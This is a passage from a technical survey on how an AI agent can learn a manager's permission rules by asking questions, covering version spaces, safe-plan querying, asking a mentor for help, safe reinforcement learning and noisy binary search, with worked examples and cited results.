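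Prior knowledge doesn't reduce the worst case, which is still 1,023 questions. It also makes it tempting to stop early, once the rules with most of the weight agree. Dasgupta points out that this is legitimate only if the weights reflect the real probabilities. If the agent learned the weights from ordinary offices and now works for a hospital, they may be badly wrong.

### Predicting permissions from other people's answers

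In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much prior knowledge helps predict people's permission decisions. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant, which needed data such as passport details to carry out requests such as booking a trip. For each kind of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. Wu and colleagues then used a language model to predict each participant's decisions from their earlier ones and from recommendations based on people who had answered similarly.

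| Requests the participant had already answered | Decisions predicted correctly | Refusals wrongly predicted as permission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

With no earlier decisions, the model had only details such as a participant's age, education, use of AI and attitude to privacy, and its accuracy was 66.9%. Participants granted 69.3% of the requests in the data, so a program that always predicted "share" would have been right slightly more often. But that program would have overridden every refusal, while the model overrode fewer than a third. Adding a participant's answers to between one and four requests raised the model's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Those answers often included more than four individual decisions, because one request could involve several kinds of data.

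When Wu and colleagues accepted only predictions that the model rated as highly confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%. But those predictions covered just 25.9% of decisions, so the user would still have to make the rest.

An accuracy of 85.1% leaves much of a person's rule undetermined. In 1,000 decisions with the same mix of permissions and refusals, the model would wrongly share data about 47 times and wrongly withhold it about 103 times. The overall accuracy doesn't show which decisions are wrong. If the office agent predicted its 1,024 cases equally well, about 153 would be wrong, and there are more than 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to choose 153 cases out of 1,024. Without an assumption linking the cases, the agent would need over 600 further answers to be sure of correcting every error.

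Errors were also common for some data that participants disagreed about strongly, with accuracy of 59.1% for payment details, 63.6% for employment details and 71.4% for driving licence numbers. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, finds that few requests get the same verdict from everybody and that the same person may share their location with one app but not another. Wu and colleagues tested only "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of the total, so the figures leave out the decisions people were least willing to settle in advance.

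### Language models that write the questions

Wu and colleagues' model learned from whatever requests a participant happened to answer. It might have learned faster by choosing the questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the questions, an approach they call *generative active task elicitation*. They compared six methods, with 388 participants in all, and three of the methods used this approach. GPT-4 wrote borderline examples for people to judge, yes/no questions about general preferences, or open-ended questions. After five minutes of questions, GPT-4 predicted the person's answers to new cases about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept.

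The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves or labels they gave to existing examples. Participants also said that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This matters for permissions because a manager can't volunteer a prohibition they haven't thought of. But GPT-4 chose its questions by following a prompt to be informative, without explicitly listing candidate rules or calculating how each question would split them, so Dasgupta's guarantee doesn't apply.

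Later systems add a calculation to choose each question. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's own predictions to estimate how much information each question would provide, then asks the most informative one. This did substantially better than prompting alone in 20 Questions and in working out users' preferences. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) combines conversation with a separate statistical model of the user's preferences, which selects the questions. In tests with simulated investors, its recommendations after only a few questions were better than those of a language model alone.

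A language model can also learn to choose the questions itself. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a small model to imitate a program that always asks the most informative question. When the answers are truthful, this rule is the same as generalised binary search. In one test, the model had to work out three hidden logic circuits using at most 18 of 24 possible questions. Training raised its success rate from 0% to 93%. On a related measure, the trained model scored 97%, compared with about 40% for the best general-purpose model in the original 2025 benchmark. The skill did not transfer to a type of task absent from its training, so a model trained on circuits can't be assumed to ask good questions about permissions.

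Eliciting people's preferences is still harder than using them. In a test of personalised summaries in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), success was much higher, often close to 100%, when simulated users volunteered their preferences than when they only answered questions. Simulated users are also easier to question than real ones. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated users lack the noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences of real people.

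Some of the newest work no longer tries to identify the whole rule. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a system that asks about some of a user's yes/no preferences and guesses the others, counting each question as a burden on the user. *VISTA* (2026) chooses the survey question that reveals most about the answers it has to predict, even if another question would reveal more about the person overall. It stops when the value of the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the best first question's value.

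## Asking only what the agent needs to know to act

An agent can often do its job safely without working out the whole rule. It only has to settle the actions it is about to take. A cautious agent that keeps track of the version space treats each proposed action in one of three ways:

- If every remaining rule permits the action, the agent goes ahead.
- If every remaining rule forbids it, the agent leaves it alone.
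- If the remaining rules disagree, the agent asks the manager or looks for another way to do the task.

This agent never does anything forbidden, provided that the manager answers truthfully and the manager's rule is in the class. That rule is always among the remaining ones, so the manager permits any action that they all permit. The guarantee holds from the first action, however many rules remain. One false approval can break it, although some ways of proving that a single action is permitted still work when some answers are wrong.

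Suppose the task is to email a customer list to a supplier at eleven at night, an action with five of the ten risk features. One question settles whether the agent may do it, whatever the rule is. If extra risk never turns a no into a yes, then after a yes the agent may also take any action with only some of those five features, and after a no it must also avoid any action with those five and more. Either answer decides 32 of the 1,024 cases.

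Asking only about the actions it needs saves an agent many questions when the manager forbids exactly one combination, which can take 1,023 questions to find. An agent whose work involves only 40 kinds of action needs at most 40 questions, because it never has to learn about the rest. It also can't take the forbidden combination by accident, as an agent that relies on random checks can. But nearly all of the manager's answers will be "permitted", and that repetition leads people to approve prompts without reading them.

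Over a long period, an agent that asks about actions only as they come up may ask more questions than one that plans ahead. Suppose a manager's blocklist contains all ten features, and every action that comes up has exactly five of them. The manager refuses each one, but when a new combination comes up, the agent still can't rule out that the blocklist contains only the five features this action lacks. It therefore has to ask about each new combination, up to 252 times, when ten questions about single features would have settled the whole rule.

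### Looking for one permitted plan

Most tasks can be done in more than one way, and the agent needs permission for only one of them. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. It can cross a carpet and dirty it, or go through a room where it has to move a box and open a door. Nobody has told the robot which of these side effects are acceptable.

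The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into free ones, which it may change, locked ones, which it may not, and unknown ones. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. Each question is about one unknown feature, and the robot stops asking when it reaches either of two outcomes:

- Some plan changes only free features, so the robot can carry it out.
- Every plan changes at least one locked feature, which proves that no safe plan exists.

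The robot starts with an estimate of how likely the user is to accept each side effect and tries to minimize the average number of questions it asks. In the terms of the office agent example, the robot needs to know only the part of the user's blocklist that affects its plans.

The method has four steps:

1. Find the plans worth considering. These are the plans that would be best under some combination of locked and free features. If only other plans would change a feature, the robot never needs to ask about it.
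2. List the unknown features that each of these plans changes.
3. List the *irreducible infeasible sets*. Each is a set of features that would block every plan if all of them were locked, but would leave some plan open if any one of them were free.
4. Choose a feature to ask about, update both lists with the answer, and repeat until the robot reaches one of the two outcomes.

We can use the list of plans to tell when no safe plan exists and the list of blocking sets to tell when one does. A safe plan exists exactly when every blocking set contains a free feature. If all the features in some blocking set are locked, no plan is safe. Conversely, if no plan is safe, the locked features together block every plan, so they must include a whole blocking set.

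### An example with three plans

Suppose the office agent has to make room for tonight's backup and has three plans:

| Plan | Side effects |
|---|---|
| Delete old logs from the live server | touches production systems, deletes data |
| Send the live server's logs to an outside service | touches production systems, leaves the organisation |
| Buy more storage | spends money |

One of the two blocking sets contains spending money and touching production systems. The other contains spending money, deleting data and sending data outside. From earlier experience, the agent estimates the chance of approval at 20% for spending money, 50% for touching production systems, and 60% each for deleting data and sending data outside.

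The simpler of two scoring methods that Zhang and colleagues propose gives a feature with approval chance p the score

p × (share of blocking sets that contain it) + (1 − p) × (share of plans that contain it).

The first term measures expected progress towards showing that a safe plan exists, and the second measures expected progress towards showing that none does. Touching production systems scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.58. Spending money scores 0.47, and the other two score 0.43 each. The agent therefore asks about production systems first.

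If the manager says no, only the storage plan is left, and one question about money settles it. If the manager says yes, the agent asks about deleting data, then sending data outside, then spending money, and stops at the first yes. The average is

1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16) = 2.28 questions,

which is the lowest possible with questions about single side effects. An agent that always pursued the plan most likely to be acceptable would begin with deleting data and need 2.82 on average.

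The agent could also ask about whole plans. If it asks first about deleting the logs, then about buying storage, then about using the outside service, it needs 2.26 questions on average and never more than three. This limit holds even if the manager's rule isn't a blocklist. However, when the manager refuses a plan with two side effects, the agent doesn't find out which one was the problem, so it learns less that would help with the next task.

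The paper's shortcut for listing the blocking sets can fail because it looks for sets that share exactly one feature with every plan. Suppose there are three side effects and three plans, and each plan has a different pair of side effects. Any two side effects then form a blocking set, but each pair shares both of its features with one of the plans. The shortcut therefore finds no blocking sets, and the program would report that a safe plan exists before asking anything. The definition in step 3 doesn't have this problem.

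### How close the scores come to the best strategy

Finding the exact best order of questions takes time that grows as 3 to the power of the number of relevant features. If the agent knew in advance which outcome it would reach, choosing questions greedily would have a guarantee like the one Golovin and Krause proved. Because it doesn't know, choosing them greedily by a score that combines both outcomes has no such guarantee.

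The simple score can lead the agent to ask more questions than necessary when one outcome is much more likely. Suppose two plans both need a side effect that the user will accept with 90% probability, and each also needs a separate side effect that the user will accept with 10% probability. Using the simple score, the agent asks about the shared side effect first and needs 2.71 questions on average. The second scoring method estimates how many more questions each outcome would take and weights the estimates by how likely the outcomes are. Using this method, the agent first asks about one of the unlikely side effects, to try to prove that neither plan will work, and needs 2.09 questions on average.

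Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on simulated grids with 10 to 14 carpets that the robot might or might not be allowed to dirty, running 200 random layouts for each setting. Both came close to the best possible number of questions. The exhaustive method achieved that number but took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. Both methods also did better overall than simpler greedy methods. A method that looked only for a safe plan did well when most carpets were likely to be free, and one that looked only for a proof that no safe plan existed did well when most were likely to be locked. On a larger grid with 40 carpets, which was too many for exhaustive search, the second scoring method came closest to the performance of a robot that already knew the answers.

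The method applies to an office agent only if the manager judges each side effect separately. If the manager may forbid combinations, such as emailing customer records, asking about whole plans is safer.

### One question to improve a safe plan

Sometimes the agent already has a permitted plan but would like a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, let it interrupt the user once, with a question about at most k side effects. The method assumes no probabilities. It chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most the agent could lose by not having asked the best question instead:

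regret(Q) = max over plans p of [V(p) − V(best plan allowed by Q ∩ p)].

Here V is the value of a plan, and p ranges over the plans worth considering that need at most k new permissions. The set Q ∩ p contains the side effects in both the question Q and plan p. In the worst case, the user accepts only what plan p needs, and the agent can use only the permissions it asked about.

Suppose postponing the backup is already permitted but worth nothing. Deleting logs from the live server is worth 10 points and needs permission to touch production systems and to delete data. Compressing the logs is worth 9 and needs only permission to touch production systems. Buying storage is also worth 9 and needs only permission to spend money. If the agent can ask about two side effects, a greedy method picks the two involved in deleting the logs, since that plan is worth the most. But if the manager would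 have allowed only spending, the agent gets 9 points less than the best permitted plan would give. If it asks about production systems and money, it gets at most 1 point less.

In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, Zhang and colleagues' method always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, and it was faster than checking every possible question. The greedy method did nearly as well when the question could cover only a few features. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. If the agent has to approximate when choosing its question, the question may be less useful, but the agent remains safe because it still treats every unconfirmed side effect as forbidden.

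### When a mistake can't be undone

These methods work with a short list of plans and side effects. In an open-ended environment, an agent may never face the same situation twice, so it has to generalize from similar ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study whether such an agent can gradually stop asking for help without causing irreparable harm.

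In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the chance that it avoids catastrophe in that round. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds, and the agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

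The first result is that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor shrinks to zero as T grows, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1. This means the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor would be perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and makes the safe action in each unrelated to the safe action in any other, so the agent has to guess in every section it hasn't asked about.

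For example, suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 equally common sections and two possible actions, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it guesses in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of them. In the proof's construction, the risk of catastrophe from a wrong action can average 1 in 40,000. At that rate, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of making 450,000 mistakes without a catastrophe.

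The positive result needs several assumptions:

- The mentor follows one fixed policy, and the agent knows a class of policies that contains it.
- The class is learnable online. Either its Littlestone dimension is finite, or its VC dimension is finite and situations don't cluster too heavily in small regions.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The difference in risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.
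- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about.

Under these assumptions, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question go to zero as T grows. The agent keeps a weight on each candidate policy, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. But if the mentor hasn't taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent asks first. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

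The proof assumes that the mentor is consistent, but not that the mentor is safe. An agent that imitates a reckless mentor can have almost no regret and still cause a catastrophe.

### Getting the work done as well

To be useful, an agent must do more than avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must earn a high reward in environments where some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

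The proof links the problem to ordinary online learning in three steps. It first converts a learner that sees every correct answer into one that sees only the answers it asks for. It then adds the similarity check, which makes the learner avoid catastrophe. Finally, it treats drifting into situations worse than the mentor's as a kind of catastrophe. If the total risk of this drift is small, the agent's situations and reward stay close to the mentor's.

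The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. It grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 result and as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a million rounds give:

| Measurements per situation | 2024 result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 questions | about 32,000 |
| 10 | about 720,000 | about 534,000 |

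With ten measurements, an agent would still ask in about half of its first million rounds. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n, the number of measurements, is large, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One reason is that it must recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which remains an open problem. Giving the agent a set of examples at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions.

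A mentor may also be unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), the agent can either act, which can cause unlimited damage, or do nothing, which is always safe and earns nothing. An agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss, but an agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would be beneficial if every situation is far from what it knows. Their algorithm acts only within a limited distance of familiar situations and does nothing where the evidence already shows harm. If situations come independently from one fixed distribution, its average loss per round goes to zero. But this agent learns about harm by causing some of it, so it can't replace a manager who wants to rule out certain actions from the start.

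### Trial and error within known limits

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) describes SABRE, an algorithm that combines this with the cautious policy. SABRE keeps a version space of possible safety rules and follows only strategies that are safe under every remaining rule. Between attempts at the task, it can query an overseer on whether particular actions are safe in situations it has already seen.

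An obvious approach would be to pursue the reward and ask whenever the remaining rules disagree. Bennett and colleagues point out that it is then hard to guarantee how quickly the disagreement shrinks or how many questions the agent will ask. SABRE works on the disagreement first:

1. It gives the program a temporary reward for reaching situations where the remaining rules disagree about some action.
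2. It runs the resulting strategy several times, using only actions already known to be safe.
3. It asks the overseer about the disputed actions in the situations it reached, and removes the rules that the answers contradict.
4. After enough rounds, it goes back to the real task and finds a good strategy among those it knows to be safe.

The number of questions grows roughly as H² log(1/ε), where H is the number of steps in an attempt and ε is how far the final strategy may fall short of the best safe one. The number of attempts grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the attempts by at least ten but only doubles the log(1/ε) factor in the bound on questions.

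In a small simulated task, SABRE made 7,000 attempts and learned a nearly optimal strategy without taking an unsafe action. It asked about roughly 0.2% of the situation-action pairs it met. A standard algorithm that ignored safety earned a similar reward but took many unsafe actions. SABRE's guarantee depends on having a fallback that is always safe, such as standing still, and on the true safety rule being in the class of candidate rules. If it isn't, the remaining rules may all permit an unsafe action.

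### A hundred million judgments

SABRE's overseer gives a definite, correct answer about each action. The agent needs to ask far more questions when the answers are noisy and it must estimate the average harm of its behaviour. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to train language models on people's judgments of their responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues want every version of the model that runs during training, including temporary variations, to stay within set limits on harm. Those limits apply to a version's average behaviour, so an individual response can still be harmful.

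The algorithm starts from a version of the model known to be safe. In each round, evaluators judge whether responses meet each limit and compare the current version's responses with those of slightly altered versions. The algorithm uses these judgments to estimate how close the model is to each limit, then changes the model by an amount small enough to stay within all of them. With high probability, every version is safe and the final one is close to the best that the limits allow.

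For an accuracy of ε and a model with d adjustable parameters, the number of human judgments grows as

1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The eighth power comes from multiplying three quantities, which for ε = 0.1 are:

- 1/ε² = 100 rounds of training
- 1/ε⁴ = 10,000 responses in each round
- 1/ε² = 100 evaluators for each response

The product is 100 million judgments. At one minute each, they would take about 190 years without a break. Halving ε multiplies this term by 256.

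The algorithm needs so many responses because it has to estimate the distance to each limit very precisely. As the model approaches a limit, small errors in this estimate affect the next change more, so the estimate has to be accurate to about ε², or 0.01. Reaching that accuracy by averaging noisy results takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 results. With direct measurements of harm instead of human judgments, the algorithm wouldn't need 100 evaluators for each response.

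At this accuracy, the second term is usually much larger, reaching about 328 billion judgments with only eight adjustable parameters. Chen and colleagues call the leading term independent of the number of parameters, but with eight parameters and equal constants, it exceeds the second term only when ε is below 1/32,768.

The formula describes only how the number of judgments grows as ε shrinks, so neither figure predicts the total needed. The constants it leaves out could change that total enormously. One of them sets how close the model may come to a limit, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of limits grows. With three limits, it is at most about 1/100,000. The result is also an upper bound for one algorithm, so another algorithm might need fewer judgments, and this one sometimes might too.

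The experiments give actual counts, but only for simulated evaluators. In a small artificial task with three limits, 2,000 rounds with the larger sample sizes required about 1.3 billion judgments. The algorithm never broke a limit, while about two thirds of a competing method's versions did. With a language model that had eight adjustable parameters and, apparently, one limit on harm, 300 rounds required about 157 million judgments. The algorithm again stayed within the limit and raised the model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. The competing method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its versions exceeded the limit by the experiment's estimates.

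## When answers contain random mistakes

Most of the counts for the office agent assume that the manager never answers wrongly. Suppose instead that each answer is wrong with probability p, perhaps because the manager is in a hurry. A mistake is an *independent error* if its chance doesn't depend on earlier answers, so that asking again helps. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) traces the formal model to a 1994 paper by Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal. The model doesn't cover persistent errors, which the manager repeats every time the question is asked.

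A single mistake can make plain halving fail. Suppose the manager's true spending limit is £300, and the agent first asks whether it may spend £501. The manager misreads the question and says yes, so the agent rules out every limit up to £500, including the correct one. The manager truthfully refuses every later amount, so the agent ends with a limit of £501.

Plain halving only asks questions that the remaining rules disagree about, so either answer fits everything the manager has said before, and the agent can't detect a mistake. The search succeeds only if all ten answers are right, which happens 35% of the time when p is 0.1 and 11% when p is 0.2. Even if only one answer in a hundred is wrong, nearly one search in ten fails.

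### Repeating each question

The simplest remedy is to ask each question R times, where R is an odd number, and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong if more than half of the R answers are wrong, which has probability

e = Σ C(R, k) pᵏ (1 − p)^(R−k), summed over k from (R + 1)/2 to R.

To be 95% confident that the majority answers to all ten questions are right, the agent needs (1 − e)¹⁰ to be at least 0.95, where e is the chance that a majority answer is wrong. So e can be at most about 0.51%. If each individual answer has a probability p = 0.1 of being wrong, asking each question five times gives e = 0.86%, which is too high, and asking seven times gives 0.27%. The agent therefore needs 70 queries in total. If p is 0.2, asking thirteen times gives 0.70% and asking fifteen times gives 0.42%, so it needs 150.

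A standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives a general formula. It shows that e is at most exp(−2R(½ − p)²), so for Q questions and a chance of failure δ it is enough to have

R ≥ ln(Q/δ) / (2(½ − p)²).

This overestimates the repeats needed, giving 17 instead of seven when p is 0.1, but it shows that they increase slowly with the number of questions and very quickly as p approaches one half. For rules in which extra risk never turns a no into a yes, the 462 questions need 13 repeats each at p = 0.1, for a total of 6,006 questions, or about 100 hours at one minute each.

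The agent can ask fewer questions if it stops repeating each one once it is confident of the answer. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) gives a proof of this well-known method. When p is 0.1, each yes multiplies the odds in favour of "permitted" by nine, and each no divides them by nine. Once one answer leads the other by three, the odds are 729 to 1, which is more than enough for each of the ten questions. Reaching that lead takes at most 3/(1 − 2p) = 3.75 repeats on average, so the whole search takes about 38 questions instead of 70. For the 462 questions, a lead of five is enough, and the total falls from 6,006 to about 2,900 on average.

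### Reweighting the rules

Repetition treats each question separately and still deletes rules after each majority vote. The agent can do better by never deleting a rule:

1. Give every rule the same weight.
2. Ask about the case that comes closest to splitting the total weight in half.
3. Multiply the weight of each rule that agrees with the answer by 1 − p, and the weight of each rule that disagrees by p.
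4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and repeat.

For a spending limit, this method is called *noisy binary search*. If p is 0.1 and the manager with the £300 limit wrongly approves £501, the limits up to £500 keep 10% of the weight instead of none. The agent next asks about £723, a little below the £751 that plain halving would choose. The manager refuses £723, then £600, then £531. Each refusal multiplies the weight of the limits up to £500 by about 1.8, from 10% to 18%, 32% and then 58%. These three truthful answers undo the mistake, and the agent next asks about £430.

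The number of questions follows from how fast the correct rule gains weight. If each question splits the weight evenly, a right answer multiplies that rule's weight by 2(1 − p) and a wrong one multiplies it by 2p. The average gain per question, measured in doublings, is

(1 − p) log₂(2(1 − p)) + p log₂(2p) = 1 − H(p),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the *binary entropy*. The correct rule starts with a weight of 1/N and needs about log₂ N doublings to dominate the others. The leading term is therefore

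log₂ N / (1 − H(p)).

In information theory, 1 − H(p) is the *capacity* of a channel that flips each bit with probability p. No question can get more than this many bits of information from an answer, so the counting bound for any class of N rules becomes log₂ N / (1 − H(p)). This equals the old bound, log₂ N, if every answer is truthful, because H is then 0. When p is one half, H is 1 and the answers carry no information.

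The spending limit has 1,001 possible values, or about 9.97 bits. The methods compare as follows:

| Chance of a wrong answer | Fixed number of repeats | Repeats until one answer leads by enough, on average | Leading term for reweighting | Reweighting with 95% confidence, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 38 | 19 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 67 | 36 | 59 |
| 0.3 | 390 | 175 | 84 | 131 |
| 0.4 | about 1,600 | 700 | 343 | 512 |

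The last column uses a bound that Burnashev and Zigangirov proved in 1974 and that Gu and Xu restate:

(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / (1 − H(p)).

It assumes that every limit is equally likely at the start. The idea of asking at the midpoint of the weight is older still. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) credits it to Horstein, who wanted to send a number over an unreliable line where the sender could see what had arrived.

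### The sharpest results

Gu and Xu settle how the average number of questions depends on both the number of possible limits and the confidence required. As N grows, the best possible average approaches

(1 − δ) log₂ N / (1 − H(p)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)).

The second term is the number of questions needed to check the result. To be confident that the limit is exactly £300, the agent has to confirm both that it may spend £300 and that it may not spend £301. The factor of 1 − δ appears because an agent that may fail 5% of the time can give up immediately on nearly one search in twenty, which lowers the average number of questions but is not something any overseer should want. When p is 0.1, the two terms add up to about 21 questions, but the formula leaves out smaller terms that still matter with only 1,001 limits, so 33 is a safer figure.

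A fixed error rate is unrealistic for a spending limit, because a manager with a limit of £300 will rarely approve £900 by mistake but may well hesitate over £305. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) assumes only that the chance of approval never rises with the amount. The agent chooses a target chance of approval, such as 50%, and looks for an amount whose chance is within a margin ε of that target, so it doesn't try to distinguish £300 from £301 if the manager can't.

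Gretta and Price's algorithm spends most of its questions on the reweighting method. The search may have moved between several amounts that are all close enough, so the algorithm can't just pick the limit with the most weight. In that case, a fair share of the amounts it asked about must be acceptable, so it sorts them, picks a few at evenly spaced positions, and runs a cruder search on those. The leading term in the number of questions matches the capacity bound, and Gretta and Price prove that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case.

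They also show why constant factors matter when a person has to answer the questions. In theory, two algorithms from 2007 need fewer questions than simple repetition, but by their estimate the better one overtakes repetition only when there are more than about 10 to the power of 100 billion possible limits. In tests equivalent to a 40% error rate, the new algorithm did better than repetition when there were about 1,000 or more possible limits. With a billion, repetition needed 2.3 times as many questions as the new algorithm.

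For safety, an agent might look for the amount that the manager approves nine times in ten, since a limit approved only half the time is a poor standing permission. For the same small margin, finding this amount takes about 36% as many questions as finding the one approved half the time, because answers that are nearly always the same vary less by chance.

### Rules that are not amounts

The reweighting method also works for other rules if the agent can find cases that split the weight well. Nowak (2009) proves this in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* for classes of rules that meet two conditions. First, there must be some mix of cases on which every rule gives a balance of yeses and noes. Second, it must be possible to move between any two cases in steps that each change only one rule's verdict. His version updates the weights as if errors were somewhat more common than they are,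 so that a few wrong answers can't lower the correct rule's weight too far. After n questions, the chance of choosing the wrong rule is at most N e^(−λn), where λ depends on the error rate and the class.

The spending limit meets these conditions, and when p is 0.1 the best value of λ is 0.1. With that value, the method is guaranteed to reach 95% confidence after about 100 questions. Repetition takes 70, although the method will probably need fewer than 100. The method has the advantage in larger problems because its bound grows in proportion to log N, while the bound for repetition has an extra logarithmic factor. Nowak conjectures that this factor is unavoidable if the agent simply repeats questions.

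Blocklists don't meet the second condition. The capacity bound for them is 19 questions at p = 0.1, but an agent that asks about one feature at a time has to settle each feature separately, which takes about 38 questions on average. *Recovering Assignments with One-Sided Noise* (2026) proves that noise can raise the number of queries above the information count in a related problem, sorting a string of n zeros and ones by unreliable comparisons. The number of comparisons needed grows at least as (n − m)(log₂ m + log₂(1/δ)), where m is the number of entries of one kind. The information count, based on the number of possible strings, is only log₂ C(n, m), and with reliable comparisons the number needed would be proportional to n.

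If three of a hundred features forbid an action, the capacity bound rises from 18 questions to 33 at p = 0.1 and 63 at p = 0.2. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) uses noisy binary search as a subroutine to find a few such items among many. This calculation assumes the error rate stays the same when the agent asks about twenty features at once. If managers are more likely to overlook something in a long list, asking about shorter lists might take fewer questions overall.

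Random mistakes make a single hidden prohibition even harder to find. If the agent asks about all 1,024 combinations once and p is 0.1, it should expect about 102 false refusals, and there is a 10% chance that the manager mistakenly approves the forbidden combination. The agent can recheck the refusals with relatively few questions, but to catch a false approval it has to ask again about the approved combinations, which make up most of the list.

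### Corrections that may be wrong

An overseer who corrects a whole proposed rule can also make mistakes. In *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017) assume that each reply is wrong with probability p < 1/2. A wrong reply can be as misleading as possible. It may accept a bad rule, reject a good one or object to a case that the proposed rule labels correctly.

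Their method represents every possible rule as a point in a network. For permission rules, two points are neighbours if the rules differ on exactly one case, and a correction is a step from the proposal to one of its neighbours. The method requires that a correction, when it is right, lies on a shortest path from the proposal to the true rule. This is always true for permission rules, because fixing one wrong label brings the proposal exactly one step closer. The manager doesn't need to know about this condition, because it concerns how the agent sets up the network.

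The agent proposes the weighted majority vote of the rules, so any correction contradicts rules with at least half of the weight. The agent then multiplies each rule's weight by 1 − p if the rule fits the reply and by p otherwise. If the manager says the proposal is right, the agent treats this as evidence for the proposed rule and continues. It saves any rule that gathers at least half of the weight. At the end, it proposes the saved rules repeatedly and returns one that the manager accepts at least half the time.

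The average number of proposals has the same leading term as noisy binary search, (1 − δ) log₂ N / (1 − H(p)). Without the factor of 1 − δ, this term is 28 proposals at p = 0.1 for rules that depend on at most three of the ten features, compared with 14 when every correction is right. For rules in which extra risk never makes a forbidden action permissible, it is 494, compared with 262.

When there is a single hidden prohibition, the agent can still save queries by proposing that everything is permitted. One such proposal was enough when the manager made no mistakes. At p = 0.1, the agent can make the proposal three times and accept the combination that the manager names at least twice, which succeeds 97% of the time. At p = 0.2, it needs seven proposals for 95% confidence.

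The final check is harder to carry out with a person. For 95% confidence at p = 0.1, the formula requires the agent to propose a single remaining rule 15 times. A manager who has just approved a rule is unlikely to reconsider it from scratch fourteen more times, so the errors would probably not be independent. The formula also requires p to be below one half, which may not hold. In a study by Siu and colleagues, people asked to judge whole sets of rules were right only 45% of the time.

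### When no rule fits the answers

All these methods assume that the correct rule is in the class and that every case has an error rate safely below one half. *Agnostic* learning drops both assumptions. Let η be the share of the manager's answers that the best rule in the class gets wrong, weighted by how often each case comes up. Some of these errors may be the manager's slips, and some may come from prohibitions that no rule in the class can express. The agent tries to find a rule whose error is at most η + ε.

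Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, prove that, for any class with VC dimension d greater than 1, there are situations in which an agent needs a number of questions of order

d η² / ε²

to succeed even half the time. The result holds when ε is at most η/2 and η is at most one quarter. For blocklists of ten features d is 10, so with η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 the expression gives 10 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 1,000 questions. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises it to 100,000. These figures show the rate of growth and not the exact minimum. The constant in the proof is only 1/125, and with the first set of numbers it guarantees little more than ten questions.

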